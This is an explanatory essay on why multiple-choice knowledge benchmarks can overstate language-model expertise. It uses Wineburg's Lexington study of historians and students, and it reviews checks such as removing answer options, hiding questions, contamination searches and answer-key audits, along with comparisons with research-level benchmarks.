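# Why knowledge-breadth benchmarks can overstate language-model competence in expert fields, and how to test research-level skills instead

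## What knowledge quizzes measure and what expert research requires

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many of the best-known benchmarks are knowledge quizzes, made up of many short questions with fixed answers on one or more subjects. The strongest models now match or beat human specialists on several of these quizzes, and people often take that as a sign that the models can do specialists' work.

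A physician, lawyer or historian spends little of the working day on short questions that someone else can already answer. Much of the job is judging sources, reasoning from incomplete evidence, and defending one interpretation against others that competent colleagues hold. Quiz scores are evidence of skill at this work only if the two are correlated, and it is not obvious that they are.

### The main quizzes

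Four quizzes come up in most discussions of expert-level models. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. MedQA takes its questions from medical licensing examinations. In a typical question, the test-taker reads a paragraph about a patient and chooses a diagnosis or the next step in treatment. GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in 2025, has 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields. Most of them require a short, exact answer instead of a choice among options.

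A question from New York State's Regents examination in global history, a high school test, shows the basic form of a knowledge-quiz item. Students must pick a major result of the Nuremberg trials. The options are the division of Germany into four occupation zones, the founding of the United Nations, the founding of NATO, and the correct answer, the holding of Nazi leaders to account for their actions. Gabriel Reich, who discusses the item in *New Directions in Assessing Historical Thinking* (Ercikan and Seixas, eds., 2015), points out that the wrong options are also factually correct, so students can't eliminate them as false. Students have to remember which event goes with Nuremberg, but the item requires no further reasoning.

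Some quiz questions test more than recall. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPQA consists of 448 four-option questions that specialists wrote to be "Google-proof". Skilled people from outside the field, with free use of the web, spent an average of over half an hour on each question and got 34% right. People who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised. Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that two independent experts answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. Many of these questions take several steps of scientific reasoning.

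Diamond includes a question only if two experts independently arrive at the same answer. This helps make the answer key reliable, but it also excludes questions on which experts disagree, and those make up a good part of the research in history or law.

GPT-4, a leading model when GPQA appeared, scored 39% on Diamond, against 25% for blind guessing. By late 2026, the leading models have surpassed the experts' score on GPQA, and they score so close to the maximum on MMLU and MedQA that these quizzes hardly distinguish strong models. Humanity's Last Exam stayed hard for longer, but models' scores on it have also risen substantially.

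### Four skills and one letter

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* that professional history depends on "evidentiary reasoning and interpretive synthesis" more than on retrieving facts. They add that benchmarks which overlook such skills make models' abilities "easy to overestimate". A single letter from the American Revolution can show what these terms mean.

On April 19, 1775, British troops and colonial militia met at Lexington, Massachusetts, and eight colonists died. Later that month Joseph Warren, president of the Massachusetts Provincial Congress, sent eyewitness depositions to Benjamin Franklin, the colonists' representative in London. *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (Wineburg, 1991) used Warren's cover letter in an experiment. In it, Warren wrote that the troops had begun the hostilities and that the Lexington company had started to disperse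 as they approached. He called the events "marks of ministerial vengeance" against a colony that had refused, "with her sister colonies, a submission to slavery". He also professed continuing loyalty to the king.

*Recall* is producing or recognising a fact learned earlier. Here it covers knowing who Franklin was, that General Gage was military governor of Massachusetts, and that the Declaration of Independence came a year later, any of which would make a quiz question.

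*Source criticism* means judging what a document can prove by considering who made it, when, why, and how it reached us. Warren led one of the two sides, gathered the depositions, and wrote for circulation among members of Parliament. The letter is therefore excellent evidence of the case the Provincial Congress wanted to make in London, but weak evidence of who fired first.

*Evidentiary reasoning* is drawing a conclusion from stated evidence and claiming no more than that evidence supports. A reader may conclude from the letter that a leader of the colony still professed loyalty to the king nine days after the bloodshed. But the letter is not enough to show that Warren meant it, or that the colonists had secretly settled on independence and were lying.

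*Interpretive synthesis* is combining conflicting evidence and rival scholarly views into one defended account. Ezra Stiles, the president of Yale College, wrote in his diary that the British commander, Major Pitcairn, insisted until his death that the colonists fired first, though he admitted he had not seen who did. A British officer at the scene admitted in his own diary that he had lost control of his troops. A historian of that morning has to decide how much weight to give each of these accounts relative to Warren's depositions, and explain why.

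The letter's purpose is also open to argument. One historian in Wineburg's experiment, drawing on a book by Jack Rakove about how hard it was to hold the colonies together, read "sister colonies" as an appeal to the rest of America. Another read the letter as an attempt to win over opinion in England by separating the king from his ministers. Both readings could be correct, but each needs an argument to support it.

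All three of the other skills depend on recall. Nobody can judge Warren's motives without knowing who Warren was, and the reading of "sister colonies" relied on a monograph. Wineburg's experiment is the classic test of how much a reader can do with recall alone.

### Historians and school students read about Lexington

Wineburg gave the same task to eight historians and eight high school seniors. *Historical Problem Solving* (1991) describes the method in full. Six of the historians held doctorates and two were doctoral candidates. Four specialised in American history, and the rest in fields as remote from it as Japan and the medieval Islamic world. The students were atypical. They had all taken four years of history and had scored at least 50% on a pretest made only of items that at least two-thirds of a national sample had answered incorrectly, according to Wineburg's article for the American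 Historical Association (1992).

Each participant read eight documents about the battle while thinking aloud. The documents included eyewitness accounts, Warren's letter, a school textbook passage and an extract from a historical novel by Howard Fast. The participants then ranked the documents by trustworthiness and chose the most accurate of three pictures of the event.

To see how much of the difference was due to factual knowledge, Wineburg also gave the historians and students a short quiz drawn from a leading American history textbook, with questions such as "What was Fort Ticonderoga?" and "Who was George Grenville?" Three of the four Americanists knew most of the answers, and the fourth scored below 60%. The other four historians averaged 35%. (Wineburg reports the medievalist's score as a third in one account and under 20% in the other.) Two of the students beat one of the historians,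 and another historian got only one more answer right than most of the students.

The two groups' quiz scores overlapped, but they read the documents very differently. Historians checked who had written a document before reading it 98% of the time, compared with 31% for students. When they ranked the documents by trustworthiness, the average correlation between historians' rankings was 0.65, where 1 means identical rankings, compared with 0.14 for students. The historians ranked the textbook last, below the novel, because it described the militiamen as standing their ground, which neither side's eyewitnesses reported. Three students, one of whom called the textbook "straight information", ranked it at or near the top.

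Historians and students also responded differently to the pictures. Historians hesitated, complained that the evidence did not settle the matter, and chose only under pressure. Students, for whom "it was a multiple-choice test," in Wineburg's phrase, mostly picked one and moved on.

One student, whom Wineburg calls Darrel, knew more history in the ordinary sense than any of the others, but this misled him. Because he knew that the Declaration of Independence was coming, he assumed that the colonists had intended independence all along and that Warren was only pretending to be loyal. The medievalist, who knew far less about the period, noticed that Warren was blaming the government but not the crown.

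The study had only sixteen participants, but it is good evidence that a fact quiz on a topic can be a poor guide to how well someone reads documents on that topic. It is much weaker evidence about why. The historians had years of training, read for a living, and had a great deal of general knowledge that the quiz did not test. For example, the specialist in Japanese history had never studied Stiles, but guessed that an eighteenth-century president of Yale was probably a clergyman, which helped make sense of his diary. A broader quiz might have separated the groups better.

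Some of the experts' readings were also uncertain. Two historians thought Stiles's use of the word "peasants" showed class contempt. Wineburg checked the Oxford English Dictionary and found that in 1775 the word could be an insult or simply mean people who worked the land, and he left open which Stiles meant. Quiz writers avoid questions like this partly because they have no answer key.

### What multiple-choice history questions draw on

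Examiners have long hoped to test these skills with multiple-choice questions, because machines can mark them. Several researchers have checked whether such questions work by having students think aloud as they answer. If a question is meant to test how students weigh evidence, they should mention weighing it as they work out their answer.

Reich did this with 13 students and 15 Regents questions, including the one on Nuremberg. Of the 185 answers clear enough to classify, 104 were correct, but in 32 of those, nearly a third, the student did not know the key fact. Some students guessed well from the wording, and one, Lawrence, used a clue in question 10 to correct his answer to question 8. In another 16 cases, students knew the fact but chose the wrong option. Reich warns against generalising from one small group, but a right answer from these students was weak evidence even of recall.

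Smith (2014), in *Assessments of historical thinking*, examined questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test that the US government gives to samples of students across the country. The test's designers wrote these questions to measure historical analysis and interpretation, but Smith heard students recalling or recognising facts, reading for comprehension, and using test-taking tactics. *Cognitive Validity* (2017), an article on questions from the same examination, drew on 27 accomplished students, so the participants were not weak students who lacked the skills.

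The evidence on multiple-choice questions is mixed. Smith also tried a new set written to require students to consider sources and compare documents. These questions prompted historical thinking more often than the older ones did, but also a good deal of irrelevant reasoning. Smith, Breakstone and Wineburg (2018), in *History Assessments of Thinking*, then gave 26 students eight short written tasks and multiple-choice versions of the same tasks. Both versions prompted historical thinking, but the written ones better identified which students were good at it, and the multiple-choice ones produced more reasoning that had nothing to do with history.

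In one such written task, which Smith and Breakstone describe in the 2015 collection, students see a painting of the first Thanksgiving and say whether it helps historians understand relations between the Pilgrims and the Wampanoag. The caption dates the event to 1621 and the painting to 1932. Many students answered from the picture alone. Some thought it useful because it showed the two peoples interacting, and others objected that they had never been so friendly. Both groups missed the 311-year gap between the event and the painting. Noticing it required hardly any knowledge of the seventeenth century.

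In the same *New Directions in Assessing Historical Thinking*, Ercikan and colleagues listened to 35 students in British Columbia work through six multiple-choice and five written tasks. Four of the multiple-choice tasks prompted more historical thinking than three of the written ones. But a test should also give higher scores to students who do more of this thinking. On each of the five written tasks, at least one sign of historical thinking was associated with significantly higher scores, but this was true of only one of the six multiple-choice tasks. With 35 students, the study could easily have missed a real link, so the contrast is only suggestive.

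### Construct validity, and the step from people to models

All of these researchers were investigating construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability people say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe traits such as extraversion directly and use questionnaires as stand-ins. Smith and Breakstone, following the measurement theorist Michael Kane, stress that validity depends on how a score is used and is not a property of the test itself. The Nuremberg question may work well enough for finding out whether a class remembers the unit on the war, but it is nearly worthless as evidence that a student can weigh testimony.

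Benchmark builders often give no evidence that their tests measure what they are meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 reviewers examined 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these articles, 78% defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Only about 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 81% scored at least some answers by exact match with a key. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

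These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also doesn't cover benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, some of which were designed with much more attention to validity. The general findings would hold even with generous allowance for both limitations.

Bean and colleagues also give an example that is directly relevant to professional examinations. Mathematics contests that ban calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, because the examiners want to test the contestants' mathematics. Testing a model on those problems gives little idea of how it would handle awkward numbers. The contests are a reasonable test of people, but they rely on assumptions about the contestants that didn't need to be stated.

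Licensing examinations rest on such assumptions. An American medical board requires a medical degree and supervised hospital work as well as a written test. By the time candidates qualify, they have examined patients and had senior doctors correct their mistakes. The written score can stand in for clinical skill partly because people usually gain the knowledge and the skill during the same years of training. A historian likewise tends to learn about the Townshend Acts by reading the letters and pamphlets of people who hated them.

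A model, by contrast, may learn the facts from textbooks, encyclopedias and practice examinations, in quantities no student could read, without having had to establish any of them from conflicting documents. In that case, a score that would mark a person as an expert would be much weaker evidence of expertise in a model. The example of Darrel and the other Lexington students suggests that even people can learn facts without learning how to establish them when their history comes mostly from textbooks.

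This is a hypothesis to test, and there are reasonable grounds to doubt it. Models also learn from many court opinions, case reports and scholarly disputes in which experts weigh evidence at length. By learning to continue such writing, a model may well learn to weigh evidence itself. Developers also train models directly on reasoning tasks. Wineburg studied sixteen people reading about an event in 1775, so we can't infer from his work how much of the skill carries over.

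If the hypothesis is true, models with equal quiz scores could differ widely on research-level tasks, which need the other three skills and which nobody can complete by recall alone. Giving a weak model the missing facts would not make it as capable as a good historian, just as a crib sheet on the Townshend Acts would not have taught the Lexington students to look at who wrote a document. If the hypothesis is false, quiz scores and research performance should rise together, and the cheaper quizzes would measure research ability nearly as well as research-level tests. Researchers can check this by comparing scores across benchmarks, but before that they can alter the quiz questions to see how much of a score reflected knowledge.

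## Checking how much of a quiz score comes from the question format

A model can choose the right option without knowing the answer by guessing, ruling out the other options, or recognising an answer it could not have produced. The question may also have been in its training data. Researchers test for these possibilities by changing one feature of the questions and comparing the scores. The table lists six such checks and what else could cause each result.

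| Check | What the result could show | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the options | A fall suggests that the model needed the options to find the answer | Some questions make no sense without options, or the grader is too strict |
| Replace the right option with "none of the other answers" | A fall suggests that the model picks the most familiar option without checking that it is right | "None" is a harder option to choose, perhaps for people too |
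| Show the options and hide the question | A score above chance suggests that the options give the answer away | The model favours one position in the list, or works out what the question was |
| Reword the question | A fall suggests that the model relied on familiar wording | The new wording is harder, or changes the answer |
| Look for test questions in the training data | Higher scores on those questions suggest memorisation | Those questions are easier |
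| Check the answer key | Errors mean that the quiz marks some right answers wrong | The reviewer makes the same mistakes as the models |

### Withholding the options

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) applied several of these checks to the same medical questions. They tested fourteen models from six developers on 3,076 questions from four benchmarks: MedQA; MedMCQA, taken from Indian medical entrance examinations; MedBullets, a set of practice cases for the American licensing examination; and PubMedQA, where models answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" based on a study's abstract. When the models were shown the answer options, the two best each scored 94.7% on MedQA, where the reference score for human experts is 87%. On MedMCQA they scored 83.8%, below the experts' 90%.

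Nananukul and Kejriwal then removed the options from 2,576 questions, leaving out PubMedQA because each of its answers is one of the same three words. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each free-form answer with the answer key. Across the twelve models in the main comparison, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and each model lost between 24 and 40 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Luna, which did best without options, fell from 89.8% to 65.9%.

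Part of this fall is the loss of lucky guesses. Suppose a model can correctly answer a fraction *k* of the questions without guessing and picks at random among four options on the rest. Its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. If that equals 0.823, then *k* is 0.764, so blind guessing explains about 6 of the 31 points. It explains more for weak models, which guess on more questions. It accounts for about 12 of the 33 points that Llama 3.1 8B lost, but only 3 of the 24 that GPT-5.6 Luna lost.

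Test-takers who half-know a subject rule out the options that look wrong and guess among the others, but this alone would not explain the models' score of 82.3%. If the models knew only the 50.9% of answers they could produce unaided, and could always rule out two wrong options on the remaining questions, they would score about 75%. To reach 82.3%, they had to get 64% of the remaining questions right. Either they often recognise the right answer when they see it, or the version without options understates what they know.

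*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how much models gain from eliminating wrong options. The researchers grouped questions on the same topic, put all their options into one long list, and asked models to match each question with its answer. A model that recognises the right answer should lose nothing, since that answer is still in the list, but ruling out a few options no longer helps much. On GPQA, with 20 options for every five questions, the strongest model fell from 88.7% to 81.2%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, it lost only about one point, while the weaker Gemma 4 26B fell from 72.5% to 51.8%.

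When Eltahir and colleagues filled the long list with answers to unrelated questions, on a reading-comprehension benchmark, no text model scored below its ordinary multiple-choice result, so the list's length alone did not lower scores. This suggests that strong models gain much more from recognizing the right answer than from eliminating wrong ones. The comparison is rough, though, because the medical questions were different and Eltahir and colleagues kept the models' reasoning to a minimum.

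A grader that rejected correct answers would also make the fall look too large. Nananukul and Kejriwal had a licensed veterinarian review 50 of the grader's verdicts, and the veterinarian agreed with all 25 rejections. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the sample was small and the veterinarian saw each verdict and the grader's reason for it before judging it. If 11% of all rejections were wrong, a random sample of 25 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty, and that error rate would account for about five points of the fall. Nananukul and Kejriwal also prepared more lenient marking instructions but report no scores under them.

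I'll-posed questions are a more serious worry.

 

One MedMCQA question reads, in shortened form, "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is". Many statements about that tooth are true, so without the answer options nobody could know which one the examiner wanted. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not screen out such questions. Scores fell more on MedMCQA (36 points) than on MedQA (29 points), which would make sense if more MedMCQA questions depend on their options.

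In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) kept only questions that two annotators judged specific enough to answer without options and to have a single right answer. This removed more than half of the questions, so an unscreened set could contain many defective ones. On the screened part of GPQA Diamond, models still scored over 20% lower without options than with them. The annotators were not specialists in every subject, so some bad questions may have survived, but these seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

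Questions that ask for a diagnosis usually make sense without options. *ROUNDS* (2026) reports that average accuracy on a set of these questions fell from 76.9% to 57.0% when the options were removed, a smaller drop than in the main study. The drop varied a lot by dataset. On one set of dermatology cases, average accuracy fell from 79.7% to 44.3%.

The models in the main study also used fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) when they had no options. Based on the totals that Nananukul and Kejriwal published, the models used about 2,200 tokens per question with options and 700 without, counting the prompt. The number fell by about nine-tenths for MedGemma 4B, MedGemma 27B and Qwen 3.5 9B, which were also the three models whose accuracy fell the most. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that the MedGemma models did badly because medical training makes a model rely more on the options, but shorter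 reasoning could explain it just as well.

Chandak and colleagues saw the same difference in length and offer this explanation. A model often works out an answer first, then tries again if it matches none of the options. The options then act as a check on its reasoning that a doctor with a patient doesn't have.

No human took the medical questions without options. The experts' 87% on MedQA comes from the multiple-choice version, so comparing it with a model's free-form score would be unfair. People also benefit from seeing the options, an effect medical educators call cueing. In *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions*, Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016) tested very short answer questions on 266 medical students, because real practice does not offer a list of choices. However, *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes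 test* cites an earlier review by Schuwirth and van der Vleuten, who concluded that question format has less influence on what a test measures than people tend to assume.

### Replacing the right option

Another check keeps the answer options but removes the right one. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician reviewed the altered questions, and the researchers used the 68 for which "none" was now correct.

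All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. The other four, which developers had not trained specifically to reason at length, lost 26 to 38 points, with Llama-3.3-70B falling the most, from 80.9% to 42.6%. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a case should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical facts are the same.

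That argument is too strong. In the original question, a test-taker only has to find the best option, but to choose "none" they must be confident that every other option is wrong. Guidelines for examiners advise against such options, and *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) counts them as a writing flaw. No doctors took the altered questions, so we don't know how much people's scores would drop. The study is better evidence of a difference between models, since the two reasoning models' scores dropped the least. All six models date from early 2025 or before, and the drop may be smaller for current ones.

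The way a test offers "none" as an answer also affects the results. Eltahir and colleagues deleted some right answers from their long lists and told models that they could leave a question unmatched. On the reading-comprehension benchmark, seven of eight open-weight (publicly downloadable) models still answered at least 87% of the questions that no longer had an answer. Every model did this less often when "none of these" was a listed option, but all except one then also rejected more questions that did have an answer.

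### Hiding the question

If a model can pick the right option without seeing the question, a correct answer is weak evidence that it understood the question. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested for this problem on 11,990 questions from Ukraine's examination for appellate judges. For a question about what a person under 14 may do independently, the right option is "perform minor everyday transactions" and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first uses the wording of the Civil Code, so someone who knew the code could choose it without reading the question.

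Ovcharov used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to remove questions that it could usually answer from the options alone, which left 8,128 questions. GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of these correctly with the question hidden, compared with 25% expected by chance. Screening a quiz with one model evidently does not prevent a stronger model from answering many of the remaining questions from the options alone.

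A model can also score above chance by habitually choosing the same position. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% with the question hidden, but only because it chose option A 92% of the time and A was right more often than the other letters. After Ovcharov subtracted the effect of such habits, four of eighteen models kept a sizeable advantage, from 8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 26.5 for GPT-5.6. The problem also depends on how examiners write the options. In another set of law questions, the options were combinations such as "i and iii", which referred to statements in the question, and models did no better than chance when the question was hidden.

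GPT-5.6 seems to be using knowledge of what the law says, although not to answer the examiner's question, so not all of this is cheating. A model may also infer the hidden question from the options. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. The question is probably about recycling, which would make the soda can the answer.

To separate these cases, Balepur and colleagues asked models to guess the question as well as the answer, and counted a shortcut only when the guessed question was wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, this reduced the share of questions with apparent shortcuts from 83% to 6%. On MMLU, the share was 12%. Across all questions in the twelve benchmarks, models scored 77% both on questions with shortcuts and on those without. Success with the question hidden is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't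 show that the model used a shortcut when it could see the question.

### Rewording the question

A model that knows a fact should be able to use it however the question is worded. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions in two ways. One version used different words, and the other described people and things indirectly instead of naming them. Six models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. In law and ethics, scores fell by almost 20 points on the indirect versions.

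These results deserve little weight. There were only about 17 questions per subject, and an indirect description also makes the model work out what is being described. GPT-4o itself did 9 points better on the paraphrases than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, barely above chance. That is so low for that model that a fault in the set-up seems likely.

Researchers can change the order of the options with much less risk of altering the question. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, found that reordering the options on MMLU changed how models ranked. The check takes little effort, and any quiz result that depends on the order of the options is not a reliable measure of knowledge.

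### Looking for contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Most developers don't publish that data, so researchers have to look for indirect signs. They can search the web for a question, assuming that training data includes much of the web. They can also hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. A wrong option is a useful part to hide because the examiner invented its exact wording, which is hard to work out from knowledge of the subject.

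Estimates of MMLU contamination vary widely with the method used. Reddy and Karmakar found signs of contamination in 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions by web search, but in 72.5% by asking models to fill in hidden text. The higher figure counts a question if the model could supply one missing word, which a reader can often do from the rest of the sentence. When the hidden text was a wrong answer option, the models reproduced it exactly only 14% of the time. Balepur and colleagues used a different search engine, had a model read the results, and found 45% of their MMLU sample online.

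Balepur and colleagues found that models averaged 85% on MMLU questions that were online and 75% on the others, so dropping the online questions would lower the overall score by four or five points. That may overstate the effect of contamination, since widely copied questions could be easier to begin with. In eight of the twelve benchmarks, models did slightly worse on the questions that were online.

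Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The two strongest models did this for about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest for 9%. The twelve models averaged 81.0% accuracy on the questions they could not reconstruct, compared with 88.4% on the ones they could. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 88.6% on the questions it could not reconstruct, close to its overall 89.8%. If high scores came from memorised questions, accuracy should have fallen much further on the questions that a model could not reconstruct.

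Most of the reconstructions probably did not come from memory. Two separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 of them and agreed that 107 could have come from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. Neither run found a reconstruction that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, they found no clear link between reconstructing it and answering it correctly. This suggests that the 7-point difference arose because some questions are easier both to reconstruct and to answer.

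They also gave models the first half of each of 180 questions and asked for the rest. Naming the benchmark should help a model that has memorised it, but it made no difference to how closely the completions matched the original text on average. Models produced near-exact completions in only 10 of 2,160 attempts with the name and 4 without. These results make memorised questions an unlikely explanation for most of the models' success on these medical quizzes, but they don't rule out contamination, because a model can learn from a question without being able to repeat it.

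### Checking the answer key

Wrong answer keys usually make a good model look worse than it is. All twelve models in the medical study missed the same 107 questions, and at least eight models chose the same "wrong" option on 94 of them. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the keys of 612 questions without seeing the models' answers. A second reviewer then tried to defend each key that the first had flagged.

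After both reviews, 125 questions were still flagged. They included 65 of the 107 questions that every model had missed, but none of the 60 sampled questions that every model had answered correctly. Of those 65, only 19 had an answer key that was plainly wrong or out of date. The rest were ambiguous or had a second defensible answer. Removing the 125 questions raised every model's score by two or three points and barely changed the ranking. No clinician checked the flags, and the auditing model may make some of the same mistakes as the tested models.

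Trying to make a quiz harder can add errors of this kind. The developers of MMLU-Pro used a language model to write extra wrong options for MMLU questions. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes. The answer key has "zero", but one of the options marked wrong is "does not change". A model that picks "does not change" loses a mark for a correct answer. The same quiz can therefore overstate a model's knowledge by showing it the answers and understate it by marking correct answers wrong.

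A model that kept its score through all six checks would have shown that it can produce answers, not just recognise them. This is better evidence of knowledge than a multiple-choice score, but most of it is still evidence of recall. Some of the medical cases take reasoning, but the examiner has already chosen which symptoms to mention and knows the answer. Doctors have to find out the symptoms themselves, as some newer clinical tests require, and a historian reading Warren's letter has no answer key.

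## Checking whether a quiz score predicts expert work

A quiz that mostly tests recall can still be useful if the models that recall more also do better research. But people who cite quiz scores often conflate two claims. The ranking claim is that the model with the higher quiz score is the better researcher, and the level claim is that a model that scores 90% can do an expert's work. The invented scores below fit the ranking claim perfectly but contradict the level claim.

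| | Quiz score | Research tasks done to an expert's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 2% |
| Model B | 75% | 6% |
| Model C | 85% | 12% |
| Model D | 90% | 20% |
| Human specialists | 70% | 80% |

Anyone choosing among these four models could safely rely on the quiz scores. But an employer who replaced specialists with Model D because it beat them by 20 points on the quiz would get usable work one time in five. The ranking holds only among the models, since the specialists come fourth on the quiz and first on the research tasks.

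Differences between scores are hard to interpret too. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4.

### Scores on different benchmarks rise together

The evidence for the ranking claim is fairly good. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore a decent guide to its rank in coding.

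This agreement lets Epoch AI combine 41 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). An S-shaped curve links a model's capability *C* to its expected score on a benchmark of difficulty *D*. In its simplest form, with *a* setting how steep the curve is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Suppose *a* is 1, a quiz has difficulty 0, and a set of research tasks has difficulty 5. A model with capability 3 would score 95% on the quiz and 12% on the research tasks. A better model, with capability 5, would score 99% and 50%. So when a single ability underlies both scores, models can rank in the same order on both tests but score very differently on each, and a gain that hardly shows on the quiz can be large on the research tasks.

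Real scores are not quite this tidy. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models. This "general capability" component captured about half of the variation, and GPQA Diamond had the largest weight in it. A second, borderline significant component mostly distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at operating software but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics.

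Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. One deep ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may work separately on each skill that customers want, so that scores rise together only because this work happens at the same time. If there is one deep ability, a model that gets better at science questions should also get better at reading Joseph Warren's letter; otherwise, it may improve at source criticism only when somebody trains it to. Epoch AI still treated this as an open question in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026).

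The correlations are also less useful than they look for choosing a model today. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks tend to agree for this reason when the models' release dates span a wide range. Comparing models released around the same time is a fairer check.

### A quiz near its maximum stops ranking models

The scores in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, allow a small check of this kind. The table gives five recent models' results on GPQA Diamond and on Terminal-Bench Science, in which models carry out scientific workflows taken from researchers' own work.

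| Model | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 22.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 21.4% |

The top model answered only about seven more of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly than the bottom one. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 tied on this quiz but were 23 points apart on the scientific workflows. GPT-5.6 Sol answered about two more quiz questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but scored less than half as high on the workflows.

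The exact figures depend on the set-up. The leaderboard summary on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* page gives Fable 5.1 only 40.0% on Terminal-Bench Science. Still, GPQA evidently can't be used to rank these models any more. In *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis lists it among its "legacy evaluations", along with MMLU-Pro and the full version of Humanity's Last Exam.

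### Separating abilities from model size

If every benchmark correlates with every other, it is hard to tell what any of them measures. Psychologists therefore check whether tests of the same ability agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) looked for both patterns in the scores of 4,395 publicly downloadable models on 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles. The puzzles, from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, test skills such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them.

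Kearns used factor analysis, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error specific to that test. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so a hidden "general ability" might really be model size. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the puzzles shared and tended to be higher in larger models.

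Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model" in which a language model's size influences its abilities and an S-shaped curve links those abilities to scores. Three factors now accounted for most of the shared variation, with 41%, 36% and 14%. They roughly covered simple counting and parsing, common-sense and semantic judgement, and tracking information over many steps. Kearns concludes that the single general factor was an illusion produced by size.

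The results don't fully support that conclusion. A version with the S-shaped curve but without model size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor more than the inclusion of size did. All three factors also rose with size, and Kearns's method allows factors to correlate, so something general could still lie behind them. When Kearns adjusted the scores for size, the average correlation between puzzle sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. Earlier results also conflict. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one study found three factors and another found only one.

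Kearns's second experiment tests prediction more directly. Kearns left out one puzzle set at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lower-scoring 80% of models to learn how those abilities related to scores on the missing set, and predicted the scores of the top 20% from that relationship. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.16 for Kearns's method, 1.47 for an earlier method, and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. Scores on the other sets predicted performance much better than model size did, but Kearns's advantage over the earlier method was not statistically significant.

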